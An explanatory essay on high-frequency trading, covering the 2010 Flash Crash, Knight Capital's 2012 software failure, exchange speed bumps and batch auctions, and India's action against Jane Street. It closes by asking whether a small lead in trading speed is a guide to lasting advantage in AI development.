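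Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated trading programs with private information about a share's value. Each program earns more if all of them trade cautiously, since heavy trading moves the price and reveals what they know. The programs learned to hold back without communicating. In some markets, an unusually large price move led them to trade aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had stopped holding back. In others, they held back because they learned badly. A program that tried an aggressive trade and had bad luck gave that strategy a low score, stopped using it and never learned that it was profitable on average.

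The competing programs are identical in both papers' main experiments, so the results provide little evidence about what a slightly better learner would gain. They suggest that a small group of firms would share high profits, but so far this evidence comes only from simulations. The high profits of 2026 don't confirm it, because volatile markets would have raised every firm's revenue anyway.

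## Flash crashes and the collapse of Knight Capital

Fast automated trading has also caused sudden losses, across whole markets and at single firms. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in under five minutes and soon recovered. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, buy and sell billions of dollars of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes. The error cost the firm more than $460 million.

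### 6 May 2010, from 2:32 to 3:08

The official account of the Flash Crash is a joint report by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. They traced the crash to the E-mini, the S&P 500 future that trades in Chicago. Prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy the E-mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

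At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in shares it owned. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

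It used a program that was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Such a program is meant to sell quickly only when the market is busy enough to absorb the sales. But trading volume includes contracts that fast firms pass back and forth. If ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast firms also trade 20,000 among themselves, it sells 2,700, even though no additional investor wants to buy. The program actually sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,600 a minute. In an earlier sale within the previous twelve months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

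| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast firms and others buy from the program; fast firms build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast firms sell about 2,000 contracts; the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast firms trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of offers to buy remain; the exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
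| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse, then recover |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

Some of the worst prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 a share to one cent and was back near $40 within minutes. Market makers who had to keep a bid in the book at all times often met the requirement with a one-cent placeholder that they never expected to trade. When the real bids disappeared, sell orders were filled at the placeholder prices. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

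Many of the firms that had withdrawn told SEC staff that prices were moving so fast that they suspected faulty data, or that they had reached their own risk limits. Berman was struck by Procter & Gamble, whose stock was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. He asked why nobody in the market had found $25 million to buy the stock at the 23% discount. It rose by more than 25% in the following five minutes.

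### What the fast firms contributed

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every regular daytime E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, using records that identified more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time, and classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders.

Those 16 accounts did about 34% of the trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash. But their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order. They could only hold contracts briefly and pass them on, often to one another. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought.

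The accounts also traded like the snipers in the London races. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that took standing offers. Their share rose to 58% just before the offers at a price ran out, and dropped to 15% just after the price went up. They followed much the same pattern on 6 May.

The researchers compared changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second, to test whether the accounts behaved differently in the crash. The fast accounts usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. That relationship did not detectably change during the fall, but the behaviour of slower market makers did. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change.

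A 2011 draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues stated the conclusion more strongly, saying that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. The published article omits that wording but still reports that these traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further. The two versions are compatible, because the same behaviour can do more harm in a thinner market. A sale of 2,000 contracts would have used up 2% of the morning's standing offers to buy, but 13% of the 15,000 left at 2:40.

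The SEC found a similar pattern in the share market. Seventeen high-frequency firms did between 40% and 50% of trading by value on 6 May, about as much as on the surrounding days. They took as many offers as they supplied, and they became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45. Berman said they did not directly cause the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

### A trader in London and a divided market

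CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. He had been "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. According to Hedgeweek's report on the court order that settled the case, Sarao's main program kept sell orders worth between $170 million and $200 million in the book on the day of the crash, 20% to 29% of all sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC says the court order found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the book. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, so no trial tested how much he contributed to the crash.

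Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper with the same main title as Kirilenko's, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. He kept his orders several steps away from the current price, where nobody would trade with them. The researchers rebuilt the order book for various days and found that imbalances so far from the price had little or no relationship with later price changes. They concede that some firms' programs might have withdrawn in response to the distant orders, which nobody can now check. The CFTC accused Sarao of manipulating the market for about five years, but it did not crash on the other days. He was at most one of several contributors. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he spent four months in jail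 and helped the government identify other cheats.

Another explanation is that trading in the same or similar securities was spread across many venues. Firms normally connect these venues by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high, so a large seller on one can reach buyers on all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call suggestive evidence in *The Flash Crash* that this link broke, leaving the fund company to find buyers in the E-mini market alone. They add in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across venues were also the first to crash. Ananth Madhavan found in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) that the more fragmented a security's trading was, the more extreme its price moves tended to be.

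Fragmentation helps to explain why some shares collapsed and others did not, and why the crash was so expensive for the seller. It explains less well how the crash began, because the E-mini, which trades on only one exchange, fell first. The regulators' original account still fits the evidence best. In that account, a very large order, carried out carelessly when traders were nervous, started the fall, and fast firms with little capacity to hold contracts sped it up.

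### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled orders for brokers and traded for itself, which together made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains what went wrong.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For an order to buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 and stop when all of them had been filled. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares to another part of the router, without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

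In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe as long as Knight replaced the old code on every server. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

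At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. While trying to find the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made them run Power Peg too. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares.

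A firm that trades like this loses money because it moves prices against itself. If it buys so much of a $10 stock that the price climbs steadily to $11, it pays about $10.50 a share on average and loses about 50 cents a share when the price falls back to $10. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Senior staff could see the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. The monitoring program relied on people to notice when an account exceeded its limit, but it did not display the limits.

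Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. Its share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in return for securities they could convert into roughly 70% of the company. The group included the bank Jefferies, the investment firm Blackstone and GETCO, which merged with Knight the next year. Knight also paid $12 million to settle charges brought by the SEC (2013) in the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

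### Ordinary mistakes at high speed

The competition for speed gives firms a reason to skimp on checks. Checking each order before sending it takes time, and in London the most common winning margin was only 5 to 10 microseconds. Before the SEC banned the practice in late 2010, some US brokers let fast customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them, largely to save time.

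Knight's failure does not fit that explanation well. A second technician would not have slowed any orders. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and shut the router off when they differed, without slowing orders, because the check could have run alongside the trading. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed only that system and did not review the others. Commercial pressure may have contributed, because the SEC approved the exchange's new programme only on 3 July, four weeks before it began. But the SEC did not find that haste caused the error, and the pressure would have come from a launch date rather than a race over microseconds.

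Mistakes on this scale also happened in slower markets. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's system failed to process Mizuho's cancellation, and the firm lost about 40 billion yen, then worth over $300 million.

Citigroup made a similar typing mistake on 2 May 2022. A London trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into a field for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a program that was to sell it gradually over the day. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The trader cancelled the order about a quarter of an hour later, after the program had sold $1.4 billion. The main Swedish share index briefly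 fell by about 8%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and UK regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024.

Automation shortened the time available to stop a mistake. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated systems could "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute it left the router connected. A router ten times slower than its rivals' would have been far too slow to win a race, but it could still have ruined the firm that same morning.

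### How often leaders fall this way

Knight's case shows that a leading firm can lose its independence because of one morning's error, but its strong market position survived. Brokers came back, and the business passed first to the merged company and then to Virtu.

Such collapses also seem to be rare. HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, failed after a mistaken options order in December 2013 cost it about 46 billion won, but Knight appears to be the only large US trading firm to have collapsed because of a software fault. If ten US firms were as important as Knight at any time over the past two decades, one collapse in 200 firm-years is a risk of 0.5% a year, which would give a leader a 90% chance of surviving for 20 years. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that rivals cannot count on a leader collapsing this way.

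Whether a firm survives a mistake also depends on its size relative to the loss. Citigroup's loss was trivial for a global bank, and Jane Street survived losing $15 billion in July 2026, more than 30 times what Knight lost. A leader that has built up capital from its profits is therefore harder to bring down by accident than one whose only advantage is speed.

### Harm without a culprit

The Flash Crash had a different kind of cause. Each fast firm followed a sensible rule of keeping its holdings small and withdrawing when prices stopped making sense. When many firms did this at once, they traded contracts among themselves faster, and the fund company's program, which sold more when volume rose, sped up its selling. Each firm could see only its own programs. Regulators could see more, but they needed about three months to assemble the records for the share market.

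Such a spiral can happen without computers or fast trading. On 19 October 1987 US shares fell by more than 20% in a day, partly because many large investors followed the same strategy of selling futures as prices dropped. Fast trading shortened the process from hours to minutes. It may also have left slower buyers too little time to respond, since many appeared soon after the pause.

Later episodes are a mixed test of this explanation:

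- On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by 16 basis points and rose back within 12 minutes, with no news to account for it. Staff from five US agencies found no single cause. Banks widened their quotes or stopped quoting, while fast trading firms continued to trade but offered smaller amounts. This is the closest parallel to 2010.
- On 24 August 2015 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. Heavy losses in China had already alarmed investors, so much of the fall had an ordinary cause. Safeguards adopted after 2010 then paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, market makers could not tell what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds fell much further than their contents.
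- In April 2025 a false report that the United States might pause new tariffs sent share prices sharply up and then down again within minutes. INSEAD Knowledge mentions an earlier case from 2013, when hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. In both cases, traders reacted to a lie before anyone could check it.
- On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. Each forced sale lowered prices and triggered others. Lending rules, rather than a race for speed, drove that spiral.

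So the danger comes from automatic rules that respond to one another, and fast trading is only one source of such rules. The damage in the share and bond markets was short-lived, and in 2010 most prices recovered within the hour. None of these episodes gave a trading firm lasting control of a market.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the Flash Crash to show that simple programs can interact in unexpected ways, and that a program will keep following a reasonable assumption after it has stopped being true. His example is the fund company's program, which was built on the assumption that high volume means a market can easily absorb more sales. He also points out that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange had installed an automatic pause for events too fast for people to handle. He does not present the crash as evidence about small leads.

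That last point is plausible but less certain than the other two. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as prices fell, so traders who relied on them were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The label appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so either could have reassured buyers. The pause may also have given the reporting system time to catch up. But Berman said that most firms supplying offers in individual shares used the exchanges' own data feeds and had little trouble with the delayed ones.

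## How regulators and exchanges limited the value of speed

The crashes of 2010 and 2012 led regulators to limit the damage that fast trading can do. Those limits barely affect which firm trades first, because they apply to fast and slow firms alike. A few exchanges have changed how trading works so that being first is worth less. In 2025, India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street, the trading firm with the highest revenue, from Indian markets.

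### Limits on damage

| Rule | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (15c3-5) | 2011 | Brokers check every order against credit and size limits before it reaches an exchange |
| US price bands ("limit up–limit down") | 2013 | Exchanges block trades too far from a share's recent average price |
| US Regulation SCI | 2015 | Exchanges and clearing houses test their systems and report failures |
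| EU's MiFID II | 2018 | Trading firms test their algorithms and keep a "kill" function that cancels all their orders |

The price bands address what happened to Accenture in 2010, when its shares traded at one cent. For a large company, the bands normally lie 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. Accenture had been trading near $40, so the bands would have blocked trades below about $38. If the price stays at a band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes so that buyers can return. The pauses can also do harm, as they did to funds in August 2015.

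Checks on orders have a weaker record. Knight violated the market access rule, which had been in force for a year when the firm collapsed. Controls worked better at Citigroup in 2022, where they blocked more than half of a mistaken order. Regulation SCI doesn't cover trading firms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

In 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have made some fast trading firms in futures markets register and let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a government copy might leak. The CFTC softened the plan in 2016 and dropped it in 2020, leaving exchanges to prevent disruptions under a set of general principles.

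### A delay that lets the exchange react first

IEX, a US stock exchange that opened in 2016, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays it by about 350 microseconds. By itself, such a delay doesn't change which message arrives first. In the earlier race for a stale offer at $100.02, rival A would still have beaten the market maker's cancellation if both messages had arrived 350 microseconds later.

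The delay matters because prices from other exchanges reach IEX's computers without going through the coil:

1. Offers at $100.02 start to disappear from other exchanges, and rival A sends IEX an order to buy at that price.
2. While the order is in the coil, a published formula called the crumbling quote indicator signals that the price is about to change.
3. IEX raises the market maker's offer, usually by a cent, to $100.03.
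4. Rival A's order leaves the coil and finds nothing for sale at $100.02.

Rival A could have offered $100.03 for a share worth $100.06 and still gained three cents. Moving the offer by a cent therefore fully protects only against small price changes, but most races are over small changes. The average prize in London was half a tick.

IEX at first protected only hidden orders in this way. In 2020 the SEC let it protect publicly displayed orders too, through an order type called D-Limit. The trading firm Citadel Securities asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval, and the court refused in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Walker, 2022). The main evidence was that the indicator was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds per stock, yet 24% of the trading in IEX's displayed offers took place in that time, about 3,400 times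 the average rate. In IEX's figures for two months of 2020, the indicator was on for longer, 0.026% of the day in January and 0.125% in March, which reduces the multiple to about 940 and 180.

Citadel Securities replied that ordinary trading also comes in bursts, and that a large investor buying on every exchange at once could set off the indicator. The SEC answered that such investors generally send their IEX orders slightly earlier, so that their orders reach every exchange at the same time. IEX's figures show when the trading happened, but they can't prove that snipers did it and don't show whether investors paid less once D-Limit was available.

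### The same delay for options

IEX next proposed an options exchange with a similar design. An option is a right to buy or sell a stock at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options and 11,000 stocks. When one stock's price changes, a market maker may have to revise thousands of quotes, and rivals can snipe any that it revises too late.

The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025. Citadel Securities sued again, and lost again in May 2026. News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Delaying an order by 350 microseconds gives that news just enough time to reach IEX first, even if the order travelled the same distance instantly.

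One market maker told the SEC that it spends at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up in the speed race had driven it out of the business. IEX reported that the number of options market makers had dropped sharply over ten years while their spreads had almost doubled. Citadel Securities alone handles about 30% of trading in US share options. This evidence fits Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, which predicts heavy spending and few firms when speed is expensive. But IEX had an interest in blaming the speed race, and other things could have widened spreads.

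Neither ruling is strong evidence that the delay works, because the judges asked only whether the SEC's decision was reasonable, and IEX Options hadn't opened when the second court ruled. Rosenbaum also says investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. That figure appears to be Aquilina and colleagues' worldwide estimate for shares, which doesn't cover options.

### Delays for only some orders

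Other exchanges delay only the orders that take standing offers, so they process a market maker's cancellation immediately while holding the sniper's order. With a one-millisecond delay, the market maker that lost the earlier race by a tenth of a microsecond would have won it easily.

TSX Alpha, a Toronto exchange, began delaying some orders in September 2015. Flanagan (2015), in *Canadian Traders Adjust to TSX Alpha*, reported that the delay varied at random between one and three milliseconds. Traders who posted large enough offers avoided it.

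A delay like this also protects market makers from traders who aren't sniping. Suppose a pension fund sends orders to buy 500 shares on each of four exchanges, including Alpha. Market makers on Alpha see the other three purchases, expect the price to rise, and withdraw their offers while the fund's fourth order is still delayed. The fund then has to buy its last 500 shares at a higher price.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that Alpha's delay raised the profits of fast market makers there but harmed other market makers and overall market quality. Their 2016 draft reported higher costs across the market for traders who take offers. But a 2018 study by Anderson and colleagues, cited in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, found no direct effect on the bid-ask spread. Both findings could be right, because the spread can stay the same while more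 offers disappear before an order reaches them.

Speed was still valuable on Alpha because a market maker could benefit from the delay only by noticing trades on other exchanges and cancelling its quotes within a few milliseconds, which slow firms couldn't do. By November 2023 the exchange had switched to a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023).

Eurex introduced a similar delay for some share options in 2019. In the United States, the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe, another exchange company, to impose a four-millisecond delay throughout the day on only the orders that take offers. Cboe hadn't shown that sniping was a problem on the exchange concerned, and its delay was about eleven times as long as IEX's. The plan would also have let market makers decide when to change their prices, whereas IEX follows a published formula.

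### How a batch auction turns a race on time into a contest on price

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price, ignoring which arrived first within that period.

In the earlier example, a market maker is offering 500 shares at $100.02 when news makes each share worth $100.06. If the news comes 40 milliseconds into the 100-millisecond period, the market maker has 60 milliseconds left to cancel the offer. Even a slow firm can do that, so snipers can't buy the shares at the old price.

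Now suppose the news comes 50 microseconds before the period ends. Three rivals can react within 30 microseconds, but the market maker needs 60. The stale offer and the rivals' orders all go into the same auction. Arriving first no longer helps, so the rivals have to outbid one another. Say A bids $100.04 and B and C each bid $100.05, all for 500 shares:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares on offer |
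|---|---|---|
| $100.04 | 1,500 | 500 |
| $100.05 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $100.06 | 0 | 500 |

The auction settles at $100.05, the highest price at which all the shares sell, and B and C get 250 each. The market maker loses $5 instead of $20, while B and C gain $2.50 each. If somebody had bid $100.06, nobody would have profited from the stale offer.

In continuous trading, a firm that is always ten microseconds faster than its rivals would win every race to act on news. If trades instead take place in auctions every tenth of a second, the lead matters only when news arrives so close to the next auction that the firm can act in time and its rivals cannot. That happens with one piece of news in 10,000.

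### Taiwan's move away from auctions

The best evidence on batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction about every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Two studies of the switch reached opposite conclusions about its effect on investors' costs.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch to continuous trading, prices moved further against traders once others had taken their standing offers, as the theory of sniping predicts. The part of the spread that covers market makers' other costs and profits shrank, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. The increase was concentrated in the busiest shares, while in the less busy ones the two effects cancelled out. Measures of how accurately prices reflected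 information gave mixed results.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and estimated that Taiwan's switch to continuous trading saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. It also reported that the number of shares on offer near the current price had more than doubled. The estimated saving is tiny relative to trading volume, at 8 to 20 Taiwan dollars per million traded. It is also uncertain because the firm had no quoted spreads from the auction period and used the size of two-minute price movements instead. Those movements depend on news as well as trading costs, and the switch came just as the pandemic hit.

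Trading volume rose in both studies. Citadel Securities puts the extra growth at 15% by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise from Taiwan's 95% rise. Relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume grew by only about 8%. Some of the additional trades were probably snipes, as Indriawan and colleagues suggest.

Their study is the better guide to the effect on sniping, because it measures traders' losses after each trade. But they also had to approximate the spread during the auctions, and five-second auctions are much slower than the ones in the example above. Taiwan's experience is stronger evidence that auctions reduce losses to fast traders than it is of how much they reduce them.

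### Selling the lead to the highest bidder

An exchange can also keep the speed advantage and charge for it. Arbitrum has done this since April 2025 by auctioning a 200-millisecond head start one minute at a time. Capponi and Zhu reported encouraging early results.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers a longer period, with data now running to April 2026, and its results are less encouraging. Three bidders won 99.74% of the 494,608 auctions examined. The trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute won about 46% and 32%, and Kairos, a service that resells the head start to other traders, won about 22%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of 0.36, compared with about 0.13 for the London races. About 30% of the transactions sent with the head start still failed.

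The typical auction drew only two bids. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and in the median auction the winner bid 1.61 times that amount. If firms bid what the minute's lead was worth to them, the platform collected about 62% of that value in the median auction and the winner kept the rest.

That changed in February 2026, when Kairos began offering a dedicated service to firms that trade between Arbitrum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. Selini and Wintermute apparently began paying Kairos for each transaction and bidding less often themselves. Kairos then won 91% of the auctions, and the average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to less than $6. Kairos was selling the same head start to several traders, so its share doesn't mean that one trader dominated. But the auction could no longer capture much of the head start's value once the main bidders could buy it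 from Kairos instead of outbidding each other.

### Why most exchanges still reward speed

Exchanges that slow traders down have remained small. IEX has about 3% of US share trading. Markets Media reported that two Toronto exchanges with delays, Alpha and Aequitas NEO, had 5.4% and 4.1% of Canadian trades. An executive at Alpha's owner said there was "a natural point of saturation" for such exchanges.

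Exchanges have a financial reason to keep continuous trading, because batch auctions would reduce their income from snipers' trades and from fast connections. Before Taiwan switched to continuous trading, 19 of the world's 20 largest exchanges already used it. Cboe won permission in 2021 to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller US exchanges, but it planned to run continuous trading alongside them. The New York Stock Exchange backed Citadel Securities in the D-Limit case, and three options exchanges backed it in the later case.

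The trading firm Citadel Securities also points out that in continuous trading, a trader learns immediately whether an order has gone through and can offset the risk elsewhere, whereas in an auction the trader has to wait. Allocating shares in proportion to order size also encourages firms to ask for more than they want. In the example above, C could have raised its allocation from 250 shares to 375 by bidding for 1,500 instead of 500. These are real drawbacks, though the wait matters much less if auctions take place every tenth of a second than every five seconds.

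The main objection to IEX's design is that it lets market makers back out of offers they have already made. US brokers generally have to send an order to whichever exchange shows the best price, even if that price may change before the order arrives. A lawyer for Citadel Securities said that the options rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The studies of Alpha give this objection some support, but the objection is weaker against IEX, whose delay is much shorter and whose prices change by formula for only a small fraction of the day. Citadel Securities also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because protection from snipers most helps the slower market makers that compete with it.

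Some of those competitors have lobbied for the delay. The trading firm XTX Markets supported the SEC in the D-Limit case, and the options market maker CTC did so in the options case. A leading firm therefore faces opposition from rivals that would rather change the rules than pay to catch up.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Exchanges, like trading firms, have recently lost in court against the SEC. In October 2025 an appeals court upheld the SEC's lower cap on the fees that exchanges charge traders for access to their offers, rejecting the exchanges' argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority (Garcia, 2025).

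The 2024 rule that contains the cap also calls for half-cent price steps in many heavily traded shares. Smaller steps reduce the race to be first in the queue at a given price. If every market maker wants to sell at $100.02 and the next price down is $100.01, they compete to be first in the queue at $100.02. With half-cent steps, one of them can get ahead of the others by offering investors a better price, $100.015.

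The industry has had more success stopping rules before they become final. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers to auction many orders from small investors before a firm such as Citadel Securities could fill them. The European Union, by contrast, banned brokers from taking payment for sending customers' orders to a particular trading firm, and the last national exemptions ended on 30 June 2026. Such payments remain legal in the United States, so the ban restricts the business that replaced speed as an advantage only in Europe. EU countries also had until September 2025 to make exchanges publish the circumstances in which they halt trading.

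### India's order against Jane Street

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred Jane Street from trading on 3 July 2025, before hearing the firm's side. It accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to the order, the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up, while building a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later in the day. This kind of scheme requires enough money to move prices, but being faster than other traders isn't essential.

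SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or about $503 million, and lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited that sum. The firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

Jane Street denies the charges. Its lawyer told the tribunal hearing its appeal that the index's shares had risen at times when the firm was selling. The firm also argues that earlier investigations by the exchange and by SEBI itself had cleared it, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). Jane Street wants complete trading records, including the names of the traders on the other side. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), and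 considers the names irrelevant because it doesn't allege that those traders colluded. On 21 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the ban, the tribunal finished hearing the dispute over which documents Jane Street could see and reserved its decision, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports.

The deposit was less than five days of Jane Street's 2025 revenue. Losing access to the market was potentially far more expensive, since the firm made about 365 billion rupees (then worth $4.3 billion) in profit in India between January 2023 and March 2025, according to SEBI's order. SEBI could shut the largest trading firm out of that market overnight, before proving its case. But it had no power over Jane Street's business elsewhere, and the firm's worldwide revenue still nearly doubled in 2025.

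## Which lessons carry over to a race in AI

India's regulator shut the highest-earning trading firm out of a national market overnight. Nobody has comparable power over all the leading AI developers, which is one reason to doubt that trading is a good guide to AI. The two fields also differ at the other three steps between a small lead and lasting power, though some of those differences make a lead in AI less valuable than a lead in trading speed.

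### Capture: what second place is worth

In high-frequency trading, the second firm to reach a stale quote gets nothing, however close it was. AI developers sell to customers who weigh quality against price, so some customers still buy a slightly worse model.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a score called the Intelligence Index. It also records what each model costs to run. These models had the three highest scores on 27 October 2026:

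| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |

The scores are only roughly success rates, but if we treat them that way, Claude Opus 5.5 would complete 30 more tasks in every 1,000 than GPT-6.1 Sol. It would also cost $8,770 more, or about $290 for each additional success. A law firm might pay that, but a company sorting customer e-mails would not.

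The best model has since become more expensive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and cost $26.54 a task, the highest cost among the 73 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2".

The best model also depends on the task. In October, six models from five developers each led at least one of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leader overall but came first on a test of command-line work.

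In some uses of AI, however, the result depends on who is first. An attacker who finds a flaw in a bank's software an hour before the bank does can get in, but may fail if the bank finds it an hour earlier. Contests like this matter far more than software sales for gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Strong sales of the second-best model therefore don't show that the country or company in second place would be safe.

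### Persistence: how long first place lasts

In Stockholm, slower firms overtook faster ones within two months by buying a connection that the exchange offered to everyone. First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands even faster in late 2026:

| Date | First | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 |
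| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 |

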